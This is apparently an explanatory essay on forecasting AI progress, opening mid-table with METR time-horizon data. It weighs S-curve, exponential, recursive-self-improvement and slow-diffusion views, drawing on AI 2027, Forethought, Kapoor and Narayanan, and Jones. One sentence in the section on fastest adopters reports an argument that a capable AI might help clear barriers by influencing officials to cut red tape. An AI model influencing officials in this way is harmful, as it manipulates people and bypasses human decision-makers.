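| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.00004 seconds | 0.03 | 46,000 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 13 seconds | 5.2 | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 62 minutes | 6 | 1.1 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 83 minutes | 11 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 132 minutes | 6 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 169 minutes | 4 | 1.03 |

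The curve fits GPT-2 worst, but that error adds almost nothing to its score. In effect, the curve describes 2024 and 2025 but does not describe the five years before. A logarithmic scale suits METR's measurements better, because they are uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes, and a logarithmic scale treats a twofold error the same way for every model. Old models may be a poor guide if the trend has changed, but a forecaster can leave them out and still use logarithms.

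The table of errors contains another sign that the scores depend heavily on how the models were fitted. The two-part logistic model becomes a single logistic curve when the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero, so it should fit at least as well as the single curve. Yet its error is 204, compared with 27 for the single curve. Likewise, the two-part exponential model has an error of 2,875, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which is essentially a special case of it. This is probably because the researchers fitted the two-part models to results on individual tasks and never optimised them for the score in the table.

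Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ, and they note that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. Their two-part models also have more parameters, which tends to improve the fit whether or not the model is right. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the existing forecasts are rather than to replace them.

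An S-curve can do reasonably well even when the analysis doesn't use raw minutes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses individual task results up to GPT-5.2 and relates a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. On that scale, a curve with a ceiling predicted left-out results about as well as an exponential and two curves that can grow faster than exponentially. But the forecasts differed widely. The exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached it.

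Compared with the error table, this is better evidence that the data allowed for a plateau, but it is not evidence that a plateau was coming. The analyst had no theoretical reason for including a ceiling. One of the other curves could bend up or down, and it bent upward when fitted to the data.

### The ceiling and later models

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models. Its estimated horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, 40% above the implied ceiling of about 205. The 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone did not rule out the ceiling.

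The ceiling needs to be adjusted before it is compared with later models, because METR measured those models on an enlarged set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-measured older models on the new set, o3's horizon rose by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages puts it between 4.4 and 5.3 hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval that starts at 5.3 hours. It estimated the early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 17.4 hours, and although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, even the bottom of that interval is 8.5 hours.

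The figure for Opus 4.6 is fragile, as METR (2026) showed in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

- It falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.
- Other reasonable ways of modelling how success falls with task length lower recent horizons by up to 35%, which would leave Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours.
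- Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers them by 10–15%.

None of these changes alone brings Opus 4.6 down to the adjusted ceiling. This and the Mythos Preview result are strong evidence that AI progress did not pass the inflection point of a logistic curve in June 2025.

Ge and his co-authors nevertheless kept that claim in *Position*, the version they prepared for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The preprint's title was a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, and the new title is a statement that they are not. The abstract still places the inflection point in the past and does not mention the later models. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and this episode supports that call.

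The two-part model has held up better, mainly because it predicts a later slowdown. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so results from that spring's AI models cannot refute it. The evidence since July is less exact but does not point to a plateau. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

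However, a few months is a short test. If reasoning did reach its inflection point in June 2026, METR's measurements might be too noisy to show the slowdown yet.

### Bends predicted too early

Forecasters in other fields have also expected trends to level off too early. Astral Codex Ten cites the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency. Edition after edition forecast that the expansion of solar power would level off, but deployment kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations similarly expected falling birth rates to level off sooner than they did. South Korea's birth rate may finally have flattened last year, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

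These forecasters were right that a limit existed, since a birth rate cannot fall below zero and solar installations cannot grow forever. They went wrong by placing the slowdown close to the present, as the Wharton team did when it put its inflection point eight months before the paper. A limit may be many doublings away, and data from before the slowdown are little help in locating it.

Forecasts of a limit are more accurate when they start from its cause. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will peak, without waiting for growth to slow. Alexander thinks a good engineer could likewise have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for its successor. He wants anyone who expects AI to plateau below some worrying level to offer a comparable model, with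 estimates of data-centre growth and algorithmic progress.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a partial explanation of this kind. It estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it is the main method behind reasoning models. A developer that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips, but one that already devotes half can only double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power, and that growth may also slow.

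Reinforcement learning also applies to fewer kinds of work than the time-horizon chart might suggest. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The gains from reasoning could therefore level off at different times in different kinds of work.

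Progress would not necessarily plateau if reinforcement learning could no longer be expanded. Based on the figures in *METR Time Horizons*, growth might slow from tenfold a year to nearer the old rate of threefold, which is still exponential. A plateau would require the other sources of improvement to run out too, with no new technology to replace them.

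## The case for faster-than-exponential growth

AI itself may be the next source of improvement. Developers already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems. If each generation speeds up the research behind its successor, the time between improvements shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

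The first part of this loop seems to exist. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of a recent, roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of its own AI. But a lasting twofold speed-up would only produce a steeper exponential. Faster-than-exponential growth requires the speed-up to keep increasing.

### The feedback equation

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the equation that most models of this process use. With *A* for AI capability and *k* for a constant, it can take the form

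d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*^(1+*ε*)

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *k*·*A*^*ε*. If *ε* is zero, that rate is always *k*, and growth is exponential. If *ε* is positive, the rate rises as AI improves. The solution is then

*A* = *A*₀ / (1 − *εgt*)^(1/*ε*)

where *A*₀ is the starting capability and *g* the starting growth rate. The expression in brackets falls to zero at *t* = 1/(*εg*), and *A* goes to infinity. Any positive *ε* therefore produces an infinite value at a finite date, although a small *ε* can put that date far away. The next table assumes a starting growth rate that would double capability in a year if it stayed constant.

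| *ε* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | takes 19% longer | never |
| 0 | takes the same time | never |
| 0.01 | takes 0.7% less time | 144 |
| 0.1 | takes 7% less time | 14 |
| 0.5 | takes 29% less time | 2.9 |
| 1 | takes 50% less time | 1.4 |

The value of *ε* depends on a contest between two effects, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^*λ*, where *λ* is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Meanwhile, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, at a rate set by *β*. Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips, and that *A* measures how efficiently it uses them. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers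 those chips can run, and the algebra gives

*ε* = *λ* − *β*

Growth accelerates if the extra researchers speed up progress more than rising difficulty slows it. Better software does not increase the number of human researchers, so when humans do the research, the exponent is only −*β*, and steady progress requires ever more people and chips.

Exponential growth looks like a coincidence in this equation because it requires *λ* and *β* to cancel exactly, which economists call a knife-edge condition. This is a reason to doubt that a feedback loop will settle at a constant growth rate, but it doesn't favor acceleration over deceleration, and it depends on the equation's particular form. If growth is instead proportional to *A*·log *A*, capability rises as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but still finite at any given time.

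### When each doubling takes less time

AI forecasters often use a simpler version, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 131 days, METR's January 2026 figure for models since 2023, and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

131 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 131 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,310 days

or about three years and seven months. This is the feedback equation with *ε* at about 0.15, counted one doubling at a time.

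| Doublings completed | Total growth | Days, if every doubling takes 131 | Days, if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 393 | 355 |
| 5 | 32 times | 655 | 536 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1,310 | 853 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 2,620 | 1,151 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ times | 6,550 | 1,303 |

After three doublings, the exponential and faster-than-exponential schedules are only 38 days apart, a gap that error in METR's measurements could easily obscure. By day 1,310, the exponential schedule has produced ten doublings and the faster one infinitely many.

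AI progress could not literally become infinite. The fiftieth doubling would take 18 hours and the hundredth less than six minutes, and no developer could design, train and test a new system that quickly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and United Nations demographers projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion. The model still described growth before 1960 reasonably well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that a hyperbolic model of AI can be useful if it fits a large range of capabilities better than an equally simple exponential model, even though it must eventually fail.

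The time horizon is an exception because it could become infinite without the AI having infinite ability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that time horizons are already growing faster than exponentially on software tasks that are easy to check. An AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

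Unlike the feedback argument, this one would hold even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, but it supports a weaker conclusion. An AI with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks could still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, because those tasks barely test these abilities.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind, AI 2027, uses both arguments. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

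*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder". This system would do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing power would be enough to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers. One of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend from March 2025, starting with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both gave most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time, and 10% to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% longer.

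If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The horizon that a superhuman coder needs therefore makes surprisingly little difference to when one arrives. Jurkovic's central estimate of that horizon was a month and a half of human work, about 10 doublings away, and Lifland's was ten years, about 16 doublings away. Lifland's requirement would take 28 months longer to meet at a constant doubling time, but less than eight months longer with shrinking doubling times.

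The model then adds feedback by speeding up research as AI improves. It does this whichever curve the forecaster has chosen, so even its "exponential" option grows faster than exponentially over calendar time.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting doubling times to shrink. One was that METR had found faster doubling since 2024, though Lifland and Jurkovic noted that this finding relied on few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks requires less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks, though they were unsure whether this was true of AI.

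A computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model in 2025. By the arithmetic above, the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so an AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would get there on the same day as one starting at 15 minutes. Anyone who measured a 4.5-month doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be looking at a very different trend, which makes this result less absurd than it sounds. But it shows how much the forecast depends on the 10%, which the forecasters had not derived from data and, in the original version, did not vary. titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

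Another test ran the research speed-up backwards. It implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The forecasters accepted some corrections but stood by their main conclusions. They later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence. They also disclosed an error in the code for their other method. In their example, AI should have been speeding up research by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. The error made the median forecast about nine months too early.

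### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced these methods in December 2025 with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides the process into three stages:

1. AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. The model begins with METR's trend, then adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that may get easier.
2. AI acquires the "research taste" of the best human researchers, meaning their skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results.
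3. With people no longer needed for the research, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. This can take months, or the acceleration can fizzle out until the company obtains more computing power.

The new model also corrects a mistake about a central part of the feedback argument. The forecasters had not noticed that the AI 2027 timelines model assumed software improvements do not get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software progress would stay twice as fast forever.

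The correction affects whether the loop can sustain itself. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, or an *ε* of about 0.5. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, or an *ε* of about −0.26. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. Growing computing power and better coding can still speed up progress in the other simulations. Even so, the group best known for predicting an intelligence explosion considers one driven by research taste alone less likely than not.

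*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the method again, partly because forecasters disagree strongly about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The group now gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, puts current uplift at 2, assumes the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects AI to replace the engineers entirely at an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The choice between exponential and faster growth matters less here because only about four doublings remain.

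Since METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland has moved his median forecast for when an AI will fully automate AI research from around 2030 to 2027, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Diminishing returns to research

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether software improvements alone could keep the loop going. They consider AI that can do all the work of AI research, with no additional chips. Based on evidence of how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms, they conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that *ε* in the equation could plausibly be positive.

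The follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), models how far such an explosion would go. In the model, that depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden say that both papers draw heavily on one set of estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence for a positive *ε*.

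Thorstad argues that returns to research nearly always diminish. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more. AIs doing research would face the same decline, he says, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who is looking for them.

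He is right about the trend, but his semiconductor example supports the opposing view. Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubles about every two years, so it doubled roughly 21 times over that period. Research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of output, and the feedback loop needs only more than one to accelerate. Had every doubling of chip capacity also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. The example shows that diminishing returns alone are not enough to stop an explosion, though it does not show that AI software has equally good returns.

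Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. He argues that evidence of high returns now cannot show that returns will stay high while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches much the same conclusion mathematically. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its rate of improvement, which measurements over a limited period cannot establish. Eth and Davidson's evidence is therefore much stronger support for the possibility that the loop starts than for any claim about where it ends.

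Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, as in the Elo ratings of chess programs. This objection is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in rating multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor.

### Steps that AI cannot speed up

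Faster coding cannot speed up the parts of research that are not coding. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and people must do the rest, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Automating half the work doubles the speed, 90% gives a factor of 10 and 99% a factor of 100. Someone who spends one day in ten waiting for approvals can never work more than ten times as fast, however good the software.

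Thomas Kwa builds this limit into METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a deliberately cautious alternative to the AI Futures Model. In his model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and no automated task can substitute for one that people still do. Kwa also leaves out time horizons, because a single setting that controls whether each doubling is easier than the last could move the AI Futures Model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

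Experiments are another limit, because testing an idea about AI often means training a model, which takes many chips. In Kwa's model, research output depends on labour and computing power, and labour has by far the smaller exponent, between about 0.1 and 0.35. If computing power is unchanged, automating 99% of the work multiplies effective labour by 100 but research output by only 1.6 to 5. With software feedback alone, Kwa's equations give an *ε* below zero at every setting in his range, so software efficiency grows more slowly than an exponential.

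The median simulation still passes 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and research output typically grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Growing computing power and the automation of more tasks are enough to produce these results. AI progress could therefore be fast even without an intelligence explosion.

Supporters of the feedback argument have replies to both limits. The AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people will always be better at some essential coding task. Its model lets AI automate all of them, at which point coding no longer delays the rest of the work. Eth and Davidson argue that the limit on experiments has possible workarounds, and that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training cheaper. Lifland adds that a company with a vast supply of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips.

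These replies make the limits less rigid but don't remove them. The AI Futures Project itself finds that improvements in coding matter less and less as experiments become the constraint, and adding experiments to its model pushed its median forecast for a superhuman coder back by about a year. For growth to keep accelerating, the other parts of research must speed up too, so the group puts great weight on research taste, the ability to choose better experiments and so get more out of the same chips.

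### How short the loop can get

The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI got slightly better at research every second and used each gain immediately. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work before the next round can benefit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of each round the generation time and shows that it changes the mathematics.

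With time measured in rounds, *ε* = 1, *k* = 1 and a starting capability of 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one round. If the gains arrive only at the end of each round, capability after one round is 2. Over the next four rounds it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite after any number of rounds. Reaching infinity by a finite date would take infinitely many rounds, so their length would have to shrink quickly towards zero. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would shrink fast enough, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit.

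According to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its research ability, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better algorithms can shorten training, but only down to some minimum time.

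A minimum generation time would eventually stop the growth rate from rising, but capability would keep growing. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes 131 days, and each later one takes 10% less time until rounds reach a minimum of 30 days. The fifteenth round is the first to reach that minimum, and it ends after about 1,040 days. From then on, growth is exponential, with capability doubling every 30 days. By day 1,310, when capability would have become infinite without the minimum, it has doubled 24 times, a 17-million-fold increase, compared with ten doublings at the original pace.

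According to the paper, an explosion should therefore pass through several phases. Growth begins as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. It settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, then levels off as AI nears a ceiling. A forecaster could correctly fit three different curves to different parts of this history.

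The AI Futures Project has since moved in the same direction. Its summer 2026 revision simulates the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, which earlier versions had ignored. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for training, because the speed of any explosion would depend heavily on them.

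## The case for linear progress and slow diffusion

Thorstad's chess example, in which exponentially growing computing power produced only linear gains in rating, may reflect a general rule about AI. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying resources by the same factor, exponentially growing resources produce linear progress. Change may also be gradual because businesses, professions and governments may need decades to reorganise around a new tool, however fast it improves.

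### Logarithmic returns to resources

Suppose that capability *C* rises with the logarithm of resources *R*, such as computing power, and that resources grow exponentially at rate *g*:

*C* = *a* + *b* ln *R*, with *R* = *R*₀·e^(*gt*)

Substituting the second formula into the first gives

*C* = (*a* + *b* ln *R*₀) + *bgt*

which is a straight line in time. Each year adds *bg*, or *b* times the logarithm of the factor by which resources grow that year.

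Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI, calls AI progress linear because many benchmark scores rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of resources, at least until they near their maximum. He offers this logarithmic rule as a loose description, not a measured law. In his view, capability would keep rising even after AI companies could no longer increase their budgets so quickly, because chips would still get cheaper, though such strongly diminishing returns are easy to mistake for a plateau. He calculates that if progress became three times slower after about 2029–2032, an improvement that recently took two and a half years would take about eight. Under the logarithmic rule, progress would slow that much if yearly growth in resources fell to its cube root, for example from fivefold to 1.7-fold.

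The Epoch Capabilities Index gives this view some support. GPT-5 is set at 150 points by definition, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, at 166. That is about 15 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 14. However, the same linear trend implies exponentially growing time horizons.

Models that score higher also tend to cost more to run. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* cites a benchmark of pencil puzzles on which the leading model in March 2026, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt and the lower-scoring Gemini 3 Pro cost $1.27. Spending does not explain all of the difference in scores, since the older o1 cost $0.83, about two-thirds as much as Gemini 3 Pro, but scored far lower.

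### Slower growth in chip sales

Growth in sales of AI computing power has already slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Under the logarithmic rule, the yearly gain from computing power roughly halved, since ln 6 is 1.79 and ln 2.5 is 0.92.

Chips sold are only a proxy for the computing power used to train the best models. Many of the chips belong to companies that do not train such models, and many others are used to run finished models. The next table applies the rule to other measures of computing power, all from Epoch AI. The last column compares the yearly gain with the gain from sixfold growth.

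| Measure | Growth per year | Relative yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter, 2023 | 6 times | 100% |
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 51% |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 66% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 77% |
| Training of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 90% |

OpenAI's computing power can grow faster than the industry's only if OpenAI takes a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a developer held a tenth of that stock and quadrupled its computing power each year while the total tripled, it would hold the entire stock after eight years. Chip sales are therefore more useful for forecasting AI progress in the 2030s than for predicting the next model.

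Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better techniques and data also make models three times cheaper to develop each year. If that rate held throughout, effective resources grew 18-fold a year when chip sales grew sixfold, and 7.5-fold a year afterwards. On that assumption, the yearly gain falls by 30% rather than half.

So far, even that slowdown is hard to find in measurements of AI. If the yearly gain had halved after 2023, METR's doubling time should have become twice as long, but it became shorter. It's plausible that developers took a larger share of the chips, or that reasoning training increased *b*, the gain from each doubling of resources. But if forecasters can change *b* after the fact, the rule loses most of its predictive value.

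### AI as normal technology

A forecaster can reject the logarithmic rule and still expect society to change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They divide the path from research to social change into four stages. The limits in this table come from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

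| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Development of products | An AI code editor | Models that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

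Early stages also depend on lessons from later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars, by contrast, have taken about two decades because the company has to test each improvement on real roads. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, but that Waymo had just paused driverless freeway trips across the United States after several cars entered a construction closure.

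Better models do not necessarily remove these limits. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers' work is very different from answering exam questions. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints cause the main delays. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from not modernising is obvious. In law, competition can cancel out the gains, for instance if both sides use AI to produce more documents and neither is better off.

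None of this depends on AI progress slowing down, so Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to move towards their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them, or away from it because of the next breakthrough. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Their essay also makes predictions about capability, and at least one looks weaker now. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests, but the result makes it harder to believe that skilled people are already near the limit of persuasion.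 The argument about slow adoption can hold without that belief.

Even when adoption is slow, the use of a new technology usually follows an S-curve rather than a straight line, but a slow S-curve is nearly straight for a long time. If the share of businesses using a technology took 30 years to rise from 10% to 90% along a logistic curve, the rise from 25% to 75% would take 15 of those years, at between 2.7 and 3.7 percentage points a year. A straight line would be good enough for most planning during that period, but it would work badly in the early years, when use was still compounding.

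### Weak links and economic growth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about economic growth, though he accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, but none permanently raised the growth rate. The number of transistors on people's desks has increased about 100 million times since the 1970s, while their productivity has grown far less.

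Jones's explanation is that production depends on its weak links, the tasks that machines have not improved. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The economist Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published the essay, writes in Conversable Economist that software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If it became free, buyers could spend that money on something else, and the economy would gain roughly 2%. Taylor also reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. He expects the effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two.

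In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti include weak links in a model where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth accelerates in this model, as in the feedback models of an intelligence explosion, but over 75 years. Jones summed up the result in a February 2026 talk as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. That adds about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth until 2040 and about 0.7 points over the next twenty years.

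The timing depends heavily on when the last weak links disappear. In Jones's fastest scenario, yearly growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Such disagreements can be this large because, by Amdahl's law, most of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks.

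American statistics for 2026 do not yet show a jump in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios. But part of that growth came from investment in building AI, which is weak evidence of how productive AI makes its users.

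### How widely people use AI

Adoption looks fast or slow depending on what a survey counts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. More recent figures show the same gap:

- Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.
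- A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.
- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

Many people don't use the AI capabilities they have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI built a switch into GPT-5 that chose the model automatically. They take the increase as evidence that products matter as well as models. It also suggests that some barriers to adoption can be removed quickly, since a single product update removed this one.

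### The fastest adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, argues that averages like these are the wrong measure. It argues that the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. One of their examples is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital that wants such a tool has to approve the purchase, connect it to its systems and train its staff. But a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can just type in a question, with or without the hospital's permission.

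The two sides give very different figures for how many doctors use chatbots in their clinical work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions evidently covered different things, and neither figure measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

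The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model at once, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop them from using AI to speed up their own research. A more capable AI could then help overcome the remaining barriers, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

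Evidence from 2026 suggests that some groups adopt AI very quickly. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. That pace would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it cannot last long, but it is much faster than the gradual rise in the business surveys.

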